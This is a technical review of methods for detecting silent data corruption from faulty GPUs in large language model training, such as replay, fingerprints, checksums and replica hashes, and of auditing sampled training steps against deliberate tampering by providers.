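This saving applies only to jobs that use activation checkpointing. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes an alternative, which moves activations to the main processor's memory. On dense models, this cuts peak GPU memory use by 10% while reducing throughput (tokens processed per second) by less than 1%, or by 33% to 38% while reducing throughput by a fifth. A job that saves memory only in this way does not repeat the forward pass, so it has no second result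 to compare.

The repeated pass can also give a different result on healthy hardware if the first pass changed something the second depends on. *When Activation Checkpointing Calls a Stateful Quantizer Twice*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes such a bug. The training software kept a scaling factor for converting numbers to a low-precision format and updated it on every forward pass, so the repeated pass used a different factor from the first. Training looked unstable, with occasional extreme spikes in the gradient norm. Comparing the two passes would have flagged a mismatch even though no chip was faulty, but it would also have pointed to the bug.

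### Moving the other repeats into idle time

The backward pass normally runs its calculations only once, so SpareTrain has to repeat them. It postpones many of these repeats until the GPU is waiting for data. The GPU has to keep the inputs and outputs of each postponed operation in memory until then, so a planner selects which operations to postpone.

The planner groups neighbouring operations and keeps only the tensors needed to rerun and check each group as a whole. For four operations and their gradients, it keeps 8 tensors instead of 14. The planner then picks a group that fits both the spare memory and the time the GPU spends waiting for other stages of the model.

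The remaining operations go into a queue. Suppose memory can hold three postponed operations, but the queue has five: A, C, D, E and F. The planner immediately repeats the two quickest, say C and E. At the next idle period, it repeats the combination that best fills the time, perhaps A and D, and leaves F for a later one. For mixture-of-experts models, the planner makes these last decisions during training, because the work each expert receives changes from step to step.

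The table shows throughput as a share of the unprotected job's, with 141 GB of memory per GPU and the largest batch tested for each model.

| Model | Plain duplication | SpareTrain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 67% | 89% |
| Mistral-Large | 74% | 88% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 80% | 93% |

Park and colleagues report that SpareTrain had 3% to 14% lower throughput than unprotected training and 12% to 35% higher throughput than plain duplication. A 14% loss of throughput makes training take about 16% longer.

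A low overhead can be a sign that the unprotected job was already inefficient. With memory limited to 80 GB per GPU, SpareTrain slowed Llama-3-70B training by only about 3% on average. But at the same batch size, the unprotected job ran at 56% of the speed it reached with 141 GB. The tighter limit probably left the GPUs idle for longer, which gave SpareTrain more time to repeat computations.

In a more efficient job, the repeated computations might not fit into the waiting time. Suppose a step spends 20% of its time on the forward pass, 20% on repeating the forward pass, 40% on the backward pass and 20% waiting. Repeating the backward pass takes another 40%, and at most half of that fits into the waiting time, so the step becomes at least 20% longer. Developers of large training runs try hard to reduce waiting, so the results from 32 GPUs may underestimate the slowdown in those runs.

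### Fingerprints and selective repeats

AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance, adds less overhead because it doesn't repeat the whole backward pass. Like SpareTrain, it uses the forward pass that activation checkpointing repeats, but it compares XOR fingerprints of the original and repeated outputs instead of the complete outputs. The GPU puts each pair of fingerprints in a queue and compares them when it would otherwise be idle. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for comparisons that didn't fit into the idle time.

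AEGIS also fingerprints the calculations that FlashAttention repeats internally, so some free checking remains even when a job doesn't use activation checkpointing.

For matrix products, AEGIS uses the float32 checksums described earlier and repeats a calculation only if its checksum looks suspicious. In the forward pass, it saves the most suspicious row of the first matrix and the matching row of the result, then recalculates only that row. It doesn't need to save the second matrix, which holds the model's weights and is already in memory. When the GPU calculates weight gradients, both matrices are temporary, so AEGIS uses row and column checksums to find the most suspicious entry and saves only the row and column needed to recalculate it.

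Lei and colleagues measured the added time per step on production GPU clusters, using models with 70 billion and 268 billion parameters:

| Checksums | 70B, 128 to 512 GPUs | 268B, 256 to 1,024 GPUs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows only | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1.8% to 2.1% | 1.61% |
| Rows and columns | 2.2% to 2.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | 2.35% |

The version with lower overhead leaves the weight gradients partly unprotected. Neither version's overhead rose consistently as the number of GPUs grew, because AEGIS sends no extra data between GPUs for these checks.

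Engineers can reduce the overhead further by running the checksums on a random sample of operations. In tests on 128 GPUs, the overhead rose roughly linearly with the sampling rate, and ByteDance used sampling to hold it to 0.86% in production.

These percentages may not carry over to other models. Xia and colleagues tested ATTNChecker, an earlier system that protects attention with checksums. It slowed a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 7.65% and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion by 36.7%.

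Whether full duplication is worth the extra computation depends on how often faults occur. ByteDance detected about one incident per two million GPU-hours. At that rate, a check with 10% overhead uses 200,000 GPU-hours per incident, or 20 hours on a 10,000-GPU cluster, while a check with 2% overhead uses four hours. The additional 16 hours are justified only if the 10% check catches enough incidents that the 2% check misses. This is hard to judge because nobody knows how many incidents go undetected, but AEGIS looks like the better starting point for a company that already has deterministic software.

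### The cost of finer fingerprints

More fingerprints help engineers find where an error began, but the cost rises steeply. Zheng and colleagues compared three levels of detail:

| Where the software takes fingerprints | Added time | Coverage | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At communication boundaries | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, in part, the kernel |
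| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, kernel and tensor |

Coverage here seems to mean the share of the computation that the software fingerprints directly, not the share of faults it detects. An error in an operation that isn't fingerprinted can still spread to one that is. Zheng and colleagues' complete system, which begins with fingerprints at communication boundaries, caught 91% of injected faults.

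At the finest level, a replay that normally takes an hour takes nearly eight. Zhou and colleagues fingerprinted every operation in their models and slowed training much less, roughly doubling its time at most. They define an operation as a call in the model's code, which may launch several kernels, and their software doesn't stop the GPU while it records a fingerprint. Training with a tracer that did stop the GPU took 3.75 times as long as normal, and training while saving complete tensors took about 3,000 times as long.

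Heavy instrumentation can also change the errors it is meant to measure. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell and undefined values appeared that were not in the original run. They suggest that the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce four of 20 production bugs when they used the tracer that stopped the GPU. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one machine made errors at every step until they paused it to compare each block. A clean result from a heavily instrumented run is therefore weak evidence that a GPU is sound.

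### Checking only a sample of updates

A developer can also recompute a random sample of updates in full. Checking 1% of them adds only about 1% to the computation.

Suppose k updates are bad, the checker selects each update independently with probability s, and recomputing a bad update always reveals the error. The chance of missing any one bad update is 1 − s. The chance of missing all k is (1 − s) multiplied by itself k times, so

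chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Share of updates checked | 1 bad update | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of catching an error depends on the fraction of updates checked and the number of bad ones, not on the length of the run. If three of 100,000 updates are bad, a checker that samples 1% will recompute about 1,000 updates and have only a 3% chance of finding an error. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad update, it must check 95% of all updates. Sparse sampling can therefore find a chip that keeps failing, but it is very unlikely to catch a single disastrous update.

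Finding a failing chip can also take a long time. If a chip corrupts a fraction p of updates, the first alarm comes after an average of 1/(ps) steps. With both p and s at 1%, that is 10,000 steps. If the chip corrupts only one update in a thousand, the average rises to 100,000 steps, which may be longer than the run.

The same formula applies to the gradients of individual replicas. The shadow replica that Ma and colleagues propose would check 1% of gradients in a job with 100 replicas, so it would have a 63% chance of detecting a chip that corrupted 100 gradients. If each check reveals an error only with probability d, s becomes sd in the formula. With s at 1% and d at 50%, the chance of detecting the chip falls to 39%.

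For accidental faults, checking at regular intervals can be better than random selection. If a chip fails for 100 updates in a row, checking every hundredth update is certain to include one of them, while random sampling at the same rate has a 63% chance.

Rare faults take a lot of computation to trace, even after an alarm. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computation it takes to find a defective GPU by repeated replays, the usual method. If the fault appears in every replay, the search takes 0.029% of the computation for a full training run. If it appears once in 10,000 replays, the search takes 290%.

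### When the repeat needs another chip

SpareTrain and AEGIS's forward-pass check both repeat calculations on the same chip. Suppose a chip gets a particular calculation wrong one time in a million, and the two runs fail independently. The repeat then misses an error only if it also fails and produces the same wrong result, which happens for at most one error in a million. If the chip instead makes the same mistake every time, the repeat misses every error.

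Lei and colleagues' evidence suggests that repeating a computation on the same chip often detects errors. They ran one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times on the same GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A second run would nearly always have differed from a faulty first one.

All the incidents AEGIS detected were intermittent, but it is more likely to detect such faults because it dismisses an alarm if repeating the computation gives the same wrong result.

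Some faults appear every time a calculation is run. One of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs got every 64-bit matrix multiplication in a test wrong and took 50 times as long as normal. Another made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The relevant p is therefore the error rate for the exact calculation, which may be much higher than the GPU's average and might even be 100% for particular inputs.

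Repeating the work on another chip exposes these errors unless the second chip has the same defect. But an exact comparison normally requires both chips to be the same GPU model and run the same software, so a software bug or a flaw in the GPU's design could give both the same wrong answer. When two chips disagree and neither is known to be healthy, Zheng and colleagues run the work on a third.

Independent checking takes more computation because it can't reuse the forward pass that the original chip already repeats. In data-parallel training, another replica has the same parameters and could do the check while idle, but it would first need to receive the data. Checking a small piece of a step requires sending large activations over the network, and the GPUs are often already waiting on the network. Recomputing a whole gradient requires sending only the training examples and settings, which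 is much less data, but it takes too long to fit into short idle periods.

A sensible compromise is to repeat calculations on the same chip throughout training and recompute a small random sample of gradients on other chips. Repeating a calculation on the same chip usually catches faults that occur rarely, which sampling is most likely to miss. The repeat is most likely to miss faults that occur every time, but these often corrupt many gradients, so even sparse sampling should find them. The faults most likely to escape both checks are those that occur every time on a few unusual inputs, because they repeat exactly and corrupt very few gradients.

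## Replica comparison and replay in production training runs

Companies that have publicly described their defences rely mostly on comparing replicas during training and replaying steps that look wrong. Elsen and colleagues described both methods in one of the earliest accounts, published in 2023 after a puzzling failure at the AI company Adept.

### Adept's faulty machine

The loss in one of Adept's large training runs suddenly became NaN. When the engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, the loss followed the same curve but became NaN at a different step. This suggested a hardware fault, but the software wasn't deterministic, so two runs on healthy machines could also have differed.

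The engineers switched to deterministic settings and tried again several times. The results matched exactly up to the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. One later run produced no NaN at that stage, but its loss differed slightly from that of every earlier run. The memory's error counters showed nothing unusual, so the engineers concluded that a calculation was going wrong somewhere ECC doesn't cover.

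To find the faulty machine, the team ran a small deterministic job on each machine separately and compared the results. One machine gave a different result within 1,000 seconds. After the team replaced it, training ran for weeks without another NaN. Tests that only multiply matrices did not always confirm that a machine identified this way was faulty, probably because real training also exercises data transfers and other circuits.

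In Adept's later experience, a faulty machine usually made its first error within 1,000 seconds, rarely took as long as 10,000 and almost never longer. On a 10,000-GPU cluster, 1,000 seconds of testing uses about 2,800 GPU-hours. But Adept's experience can only describe machines that failed while the engineers were watching. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found that the time between errors on a defective GPU ranged from seconds to days. A clean result after 10,000 seconds is therefore weaker evidence that a machine is sound than Adept's experience suggests.

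### What weight hashes reveal

Adept also began comparing fingerprints of each machine's weights and optimizer state at regular intervals during training. Poolside similarly compared hashes (fingerprints) of the model's weights when it trained its Laguna models on up to 6,144 GPUs. NVIDIA's training software has a built-in option to compare weight hashes, and the *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* lists a setting for the number of steps between checks.

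The check shows only errors that make the replicas differ:

| Where the error occurs | Do the replicas' parameters differ afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Forward or backward pass | No, because every replica applies the same wrong gradient |
| Adding up gradients in the all-reduce | No, because every replica receives the same wrong sum |
| Copying the finished sum from machine to machine | Yes |
| Optimizer step | Yes |
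| Parameters or optimizer state stored in memory | Yes, though an error in the optimizer state may not reach the parameters until the next step |

Most of the computation falls in the first row. The optimizer took less than 1% of each step when Poolside trained its larger model, so weight hashes directly check only a small part of the computation.

Elsen and colleagues hope that hardware that makes undetectable errors will also make detectable ones. There is some support for this, since optimizers such as AdamW usually calculate in float32, and three of the four defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined closely got float32 arithmetic wrong. But a GPU with a defect only in its 16-bit matrix circuits could corrupt gradients for a whole run without making the hashes differ.

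In Poolside's main example, one machine produced both kinds of error. It was silently producing wrong results, and the gradient norm for the whole job peaked at about a million. The machine had taken part in earlier runs, where the numbers inside the model were smaller and the symptoms were subtle. After the engineers removed it, training continued through what Poolside calls a short correction period.

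A wrong gradient alone would have left the hashes identical, so if the hashes exposed this machine, it must also have made errors after the all-reduce. There were more chances for such errors with Poolside's optimizer, Muon, than there would have been with AdamW, because Muon puts the averaged gradient through a series of matrix multiplications, which each replica does separately.

Besides the mismatch in number formats described earlier, the hashes revealed data races, errors in Poolside's communication code and several sources of randomness in Muon's matrix multiplications. Poolside fixed the randomness by switching those operations to deterministic kernels. For this check, only the calculations after the all-reduce have to be deterministic, because random rounding in one replica's gradient reaches every replica through the same average. Weight hashes are therefore easier to adopt than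 replay, which normally requires the whole step to be deterministic.

### Replaying a suspicious step

Google uses replay to find gradient errors that weight hashes miss. *Gemini* describes replaying computations deterministically to isolate wrong results, scanning idle machines for faults, and keeping spare machines ready. According to *Gemini 2.5*, finding a faulty machine on earlier large runs could still take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

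Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips spread across multiple data centres. If a step's metrics look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find where any corruption began. Within a few minutes, it usually identifies a chip that has started making intermittent errors.

Google replayed about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those replays, which implies about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000. At ten seconds per step, that would be 15 in just under 12 days. Google had expected only one event every week or two when it trained the first Gemini models. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it, and the replays come from a later run on newer chips.

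The other 94% of replayed steps were not necessarily correct. If the replay used the same chips and one of them repeated its error exactly, the checksums would match. Google's figures also can't include corrupted steps that looked normal, because the system never replayed them.

Developers outside Google can use a similar tool in NVIDIA's Megatron Core. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine* documentation describes how it diagnoses a suspicious result, such as a loss that is NaN or more than ten times the largest recent value:

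1. The tool repeats the forward and backward passes on the same GPU. If the result changes, it reports a "transient error".
2. If the result stays the same, the tool saves a checkpoint and restarts the job so that a different GPU repeats the step.
3. If the second GPU gives a different result, the tool reports a "persistent error". If the results match, it reports a "correct result", which suggests that the data or the settings caused the jump.

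Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected was intermittent, but all came from GPUs with lasting defects. NVIDIA's tool would probably label most such errors "transient", and an engineer who took the label literally would leave the defective GPU in the job.

The tool also repeats only the current step. If an error 50 steps earlier damaged the parameters and the loss jumps now, every healthy GPU will reproduce the jump, and the tool will report the result as correct. Loss and gradient-norm alarms often go off long after the original fault. NVIDIA plans to add replay of several steps. The tool is off by default.

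### Finding one machine with two rounds of replay

When a job runs on thousands of machines, engineers also need an efficient way to find the faulty one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that checks for simpler causes first. It looks for obvious hardware faults, runs diagnostic tests, restarts the job and, if necessary, undoes recent code changes. If training still fails, it searches for the source of possible silent corruption using a method called dual-phase replay.

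Suppose a job has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty:

1. ByteRobust divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers. Each group replays a smaller version of the job, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
2. It regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. The group with remainder 1, machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, fails.
3. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups.

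This gives a single answer as long as no group has more machines than there are groups, because the machines in each consecutive group then all have different remainders.

The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, the healthy machine 14 would also come under suspicion. The fault also has to appear in both rounds, and one that appears in half of all replays has only a 25% chance of doing so. The smaller version of the job has fewer layers, which makes it quicker to run but might remove the conditions that trigger the fault.

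ByteRobust needed this search for only 1.23% of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each. The figure covers failures of every kind, including crashes and network faults, so it doesn't measure how common silent corruption was. In two production jobs, resolving a NaN took 71 minutes on average and two hours at most. Without such a method, engineers at ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines in an incident where a GPU made errors only with a particular number format.

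### How SDCHunter compares two halves of a job

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a newer replay system, at ByteDance. It uses the same model and data as the original job because many defective GPUs make errors only with particular operations and values.

SDCHunter makes use of pipeline parallelism, in which each replica splits its layers into stages on different GPUs. A stage sends its results to the next stage in the forward pass and sends gradients to the previous stage in the backward pass. The search works as follows:

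1. After a loss spike or unexplained crash, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the replicas into two halves.
2. Both halves receive the same training data, so each replica has a partner in the other half that should do identical work.
3. SDCHunter takes fingerprints of the tensors that pass between pipeline stages and compares each replica's fingerprints with its partner's.
4. If two partners disagree and there is no majority, spare healthy machines run a third replay to show which one was wrong.
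5. SDCHunter removes the suspicious replica's machines, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
6. Separately from the training job, SDCHunter replays the bad step on the suspicious replica and a healthy one. This time it compares fingerprints after every layer. The first tensor that differs leads to the GPU that produced it.
7. Engineers replay the same work repeatedly on that GPU to confirm the defect.

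The first mismatch matters most because once a faulty replica's gradient enters the all-reduce, every replica in its half applies the wrong update and can differ from its partner at the next step.

Separating steps 5 and 6 shortens the interruption to training. The first replay covers fewer than 100 training steps, so the job can resume within an hour. Identifying the individual GPU takes up to another hour but doesn't delay the job. Zheng and colleagues say this diagnosis used to take several days. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter increased training time by 1.1% to 3.9%.

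SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production by the time its paper was submitted. In a test with deliberately injected faults, it caught 91% of the faults, after an average of three steps. A gradient-norm alarm in the same test caught 17%, after an average of 109 steps.

A real fault is harder to catch because it has to recur during the replay. A 100-step replay has a 63% chance of reproducing a fault that appears in one step out of 100, but only a 1% chance if the fault appears in one step out of 10,000. A short replay would almost certainly have missed the rarest faults in production, which appeared only once in 100 million replays. Engineers may have found these through longer testing. Offline stress tests using production workloads first identified ten of the 23 defective GPUs that the researchers studied in detail.

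If the original run saved fingerprints, a replay could detect the error even if the fault did not recur, because a correct replay would differ from the saved ones at the step where the error occurred. The job would have to save fingerprints throughout the run, however, because nobody knows in advance which steps will matter.

Testing GPUs before deployment isn't enough, because many defects appear later. Only 25% of the confirmed cases appeared in those tests. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance until they make errors.

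### Continuous checks with AEGIS

SDCHunter runs only after something looks wrong, such as a loss spike, while AEGIS, the detector from Lei and colleagues, checks for errors throughout training.

AEGIS has two parts, a sensor and a verifier. The sensor computes the checksums and fingerprints described earlier, and has to save its evidence immediately because the job will soon overwrite the tensors involved. The verifier can run later, when the GPU is idle. AEGIS reports corruption only after the verifier has confirmed it. Engineers can then remove the GPU and return to an earlier checkpoint.

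ByteDance used AEGIS on training jobs of around 10,000 GPUs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time monitored | 35 million GPU-hours |
| Incidents detected | 18 |
| Different faulty GPUs involved | 13 |
| Incidents that caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss | 3 |
| Added training time | 0.86% |
| Further faulty GPUs found by other methods | 1 |

Three of the incidents caused visible failures, so a replay system that started only after such a failure would have missed the other 15. An alarm on loss or gradient norm might have caught some of those, since at least one incident at ByteDance caused clear spikes in both.

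Comparing fingerprints of repeated calculations caught 12 incidents, while checksums and the warnings based on them caught six. The fingerprints covered more types of operation, and ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations to save time, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are twice as good.

Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but with so few incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if the incident rate were constant. The rate could also rise again if many GPUs develop defects after a year, as Zheng and colleagues found.

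AEGIS also traced errors to very small parts of a chip. In one case, wrong values, usually four in a row, appeared at regular intervals in the output of a matrix multiplication. The engineers traced them all to one execution unit, a small block of circuits on the GPU. Its matrix circuits gave wrong answers, while other circuits in the same unit handled the same inputs correctly.

To look for errors that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues periodically replayed whole training tasks and investigated unexplained crashes and NaN values. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS had no sensors. AEGIS may have missed others, because the replays would not have revealed a fault that didn't recur, and the crash investigations could only find faults with visible effects.

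AEGIS issues separate warnings for suspected but unconfirmed errors. At the end of each step, the replicas share the difference between the two sides of each checksum equation. AEGIS warns if one replica's difference is vastly larger than those of most others, for example a million times the 90th percentile.

There were 21 such warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over the course of a month, but offline tests never reproduced its fault. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. One was unexplained. So between 52% and 81% of the warnings pointed to a faulty GPU, depending on whether the GPU that produced six warnings was really defective.

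A confirmed mismatch can come from software rather than faulty hardware. In one case, the training software read invalid input and wrote data to the wrong place in memory, which made a repeated calculation differ from the original.

### Why vendor tests look better in some studies

Chip manufacturers supply diagnostic programs that run demanding calculations on a GPU and check the answers. Three papers from ByteDance report very different results for them:

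| Source | Defective hardware tested | Share the vendor tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Hardware in ByteDance's production environment | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPUs confirmed as defective in production | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | Eight machines that had made errors in training after passing strict testing | 25% (2 of 8) |

Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to ByteDance's GPU screening. Every GPU must pass strict stress tests before it enters a training cluster, which screens out GPUs with the easiest defects to find.

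For example, suppose 100 GPUs are defective and a test finds the same 70 every time. If engineers run the test before deployment, they remove those 70, and the other 30 go into service. Running the same test on those 30 finds none. The test's recall, the share of defective GPUs it finds, is 70% before deployment and zero afterward. In practice, recall after deployment would be above zero, because some defects worsen with use and some GPUs pass a test one day and fail it the next.

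Lei and colleagues saw such a change on a GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected another error on it, and the diagnostic tool reported the original fault again.

The 30% and 25% figures are consistent with each other, since the 25% comes from 2 of 8 machines and has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 65%. The 70% figure lies above that range, which suggests that the samples really were different. Wan and colleagues don't describe their sample in enough detail to show whether it included GPUs that had failed their first test. The two lower figures are more relevant to engineers deciding whether a GPU that has already passed its tests is safe to use.

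In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, two other offline tests also missed most of the defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, which multiplies matrices continuously, found 20% of them, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that defective chips pass manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. They say this applies to every type of computing chip in data centres, so weak testing isn't limited to GPUs or to ByteDance.

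### Faulty GPUs that nobody has found

SDCHunter detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs in its evaluation, and AEGIS detected all eight machines in its own. Neither figure gives the share of all defective GPUs that the system would find. If a cluster contains 80 defective GPUs and engineers have confirmed 40, a system that detects only those 40 scores 100%.

The problem is worse if the system being evaluated helped find the GPUs in the sample. Zheng and colleagues had already used SDCHunter to identify defective GPUs in production. The eight machines that Lei and colleagues tested had all made errors that someone had noticed. Neither comparison could include defective GPUs that every method had missed.

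The 40 GPUs that SDCHunter found may include some of the 13 that AEGIS found, so the two totals can't simply be added. ByteDance used SDCHunter alongside other detection tools, and the two papers share several authors.

Injected faults avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are. In that respect, SDCHunter's score of 91% is more informative than its score of 100%. But the 91% score applies only to the kinds of error the researchers chose to inject, and real defects may be smaller or less frequent.

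Comparing two independent searches can also give an estimate of how many faulty GPUs remain undetected. Suppose AEGIS finds 13 faulty GPUs in a cluster and a separate search finds five, including four that AEGIS had already found. This suggests that AEGIS finds about 80% of faulty GPUs and that the cluster contains about 16. The two searches have found 14 between them, so about two remain undetected.

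Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if a GPU missed by one search is no more likely than others to be missed by the second. That is doubtful here, because a GPU that makes one error in 100 million replays is hard for any search to catch. The true number of undetected GPUs would therefore probably be higher than the estimate.

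## Auditing sampled updates when tampering may be deliberate

The production systems described so far are designed to detect accidental errors. A defective GPU makes errors whether or not anyone is checking, but a person who alters updates on purpose can adapt to the checks. As the first section described, they can behave correctly during replays or make several machines agree. They can also keep each change too small to set off an alarm and write false records. SDCHunter's 91% coverage of injected faults therefore does not show how much tampering it would catch.

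Tampering is a particular concern when someone else owns the machines, such as when a small company pays a provider to train a model on its data or when strangers pool their computers. It can also happen inside a single company if an intruder takes over a machine.

### Committing to the records before the draw

An auditor who can't repeat a whole run has to check a sample of its steps, and should draw that sample only after the provider has computed the steps and can no longer edit the records. A provider who knows in advance which steps the auditor will check needs to compute only those steps correctly. One who can still edit the records after the draw can redo the chosen steps and replace the false entries.

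A commitment prevents this. The provider computes a cryptographic hash of each record (a short code for which nobody can feasibly find a second matching record) and sends it to the auditor. The record stays private, but the provider can no longer change it unnoticed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a full protocol for fine-tuning by an outside provider:

1. Before training, the client and the provider fix the base model, the settings and the dataset, and publish hashes of them.
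2. At each step, the provider hashes a record of the starting state, the batch of data and the result. Every few steps, it also saves the complete state.
3. At the end, the provider seals the run by handing over a single hash that depends on all the others.
4. Only then does the auditor draw the sample, using random numbers that did not exist before the seal.
5. For each sampled step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches. The auditor reruns training from there on separate hardware and compares the results with the sealed records.

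As in any exact replay, the saved state has to include everything that affects the next step. The hashes also have to cover the settings and batches. In a small test version, a provider could swap the base model undetected when the hashes left out the settings, and could use data it had never committed to when they left out the batches.

Sealing a record prevents later edits, but the record may have been false when it was sealed. In a 100-step test on a model with seven billion parameters, researchers planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The audit sampled ten steps. The first seven passed, and the eighth was step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. Separate targeted checks caught the false loss and the skipped update.

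That audit stopped early but still took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. The auditor replayed 34 steps to check eight, because each replay starts from an earlier checkpoint and some checks also need the step before. Auditing a 10% sample can therefore take far more than 10% of the training time.

Checking only the end of a run doesn't catch earlier tampering. If the provider tampers with step 50 and computes step 51 correctly from the altered parameters, step 51 passes. The auditor has to sample from the whole run, and a replay detects the tampering only if it includes the altered step.

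Long runs can produce more checkpoints than a provider wants to store. *SciCheck* (2026) handles this by having the trainer commit to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data). That epoch's sample is drawn immediately, using randomness from a source such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The trainer keeps the sampled segments and deletes the rest.

### What signatures add

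Digital signatures protect messages sent between machines. The sender signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who sent it and whether it changed on the way. An intruder on the network could forge the checksums described earlier, but can't alter a signed gradient in transit without the receiver being able to detect it.

A signature does not show how the sender computed the numbers. In case A of the first section, replica 3 computed 1.6 instead of 0.1. It would sign 1.6, and every other replica would accept the signature as valid.

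Signatures make accusations easier to settle, because a sender can't deny a message it signed. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, every participant signs its broadcasts, and any participant that broadcasts two different hashes of the same gradient should be banned. Even with signatures, the participants recompute one another's gradients.

### Why detection takes s + 1 copies and outvoting takes 2s + 1

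When other untrusted machines do the recomputation, we need to know how many are enough. Suppose several machines compute the same gradient, and up to s of them are bad and may agree on a wrong answer. A coordinator compares their results but can't compute the gradient itself.

The coordinator needs s + 1 copies because s copies could all be wrong and still match. With s + 1, at least one copy is correct, so any wrong copy will differ from it and the coordinator will detect the disagreement.

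A disagreement between copies shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Suppose at most s machines are bad, and of 2s copies, s correctly give 0.1 and s give 1.6. The coordinator would see the same votes if 1.6 were correct and the other half of the machines were bad, so counting votes can't identify the correct value. With 2s + 1 copies, at least s + 1 are correct and outvote the rest. One bad machine therefore takes two copies to expose and three to outvote, while five bad machines take six copies to expose and eleven to outvote.

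*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, however the work is divided or encoded, a system must compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times on average to recover the exact sum of the gradients no matter what s of the machines send. The simpler of its two methods puts the machines in groups of 2s + 1. Every machine in a group computes the same gradients, and a server takes the majority answer from each group and adds these answers together. The resulting model is identical to one trained without any bad machines.

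DRACO was tested on 45 machines, with up to five sending wrong gradients. The table shows the time per step for ResNet-152, an image-recognition model, with five bad machines. It includes the geometric median, an alternative that replaces the average with a kind of middle value and needs no extra copies.

| Seconds per step | Ordinary averaging | DRACO | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | 2 | 21 | 2 |
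| Communication | 28 | 39 | 40 |
| Encoding and combining | 0 | 8 | 212 |
| Total | 30 | 68 | 254 |

DRACO multiplied the computation by about 13 but only slightly more than doubled the step time, because the machines spent most of each step on communication. On a modern GPU cluster with fast links, the extra computation would dominate the step time, and hardly anyone would pay for eleven copies of a large training run.

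### Adding copies only after a disagreement

When every machine returns correct gradients, most of DRACO's copies are unnecessary. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) starts with f + 1 copies of each gradient, where f is the largest possible number of bad machines. If the copies match, training continues. If they differ, the coordinator has f more machines compute the same gradient, takes a majority vote over all 2f + 1 copies, and removes the machines that were wrong. Since at most f machines can be removed this way, the extra copies are needed in at most f steps.

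Their second scheme saves more by checking only at random. In each step, the machines first send ordinary gradients, and the coordinator then decides with probability q to check them. If a bad machine tampers independently with probability p in each step, its chance of remaining unidentified after t steps is at most

(1 − qp)ᵗ

The expected share of computed gradients that go into the model is at least

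1 − q × 2f / (2f + 1)

With five bad machines and checks on one step in ten, at least 91% of the gradients are useful, compared with about 9% for DRACO. A bad machine that tampers in a tenth of its steps has about a 5% chance of going undetected for 300 steps.

Until the first of the five machines is caught, however, bad updates get through. During that time, the chance that a step contains a wrong gradient and escapes a check is (1 − 0.9⁵) × 0.9, or about 37%.

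Gupta and Vaidya accept this because their guarantee concerns where training eventually ends up. They assume training reaches the same minimum from any starting point, so tampering does no lasting harm once it stops. That assumption is reasonable for simple models but not for a large neural network, which can end up at many different minima and is trained on a limited budget.

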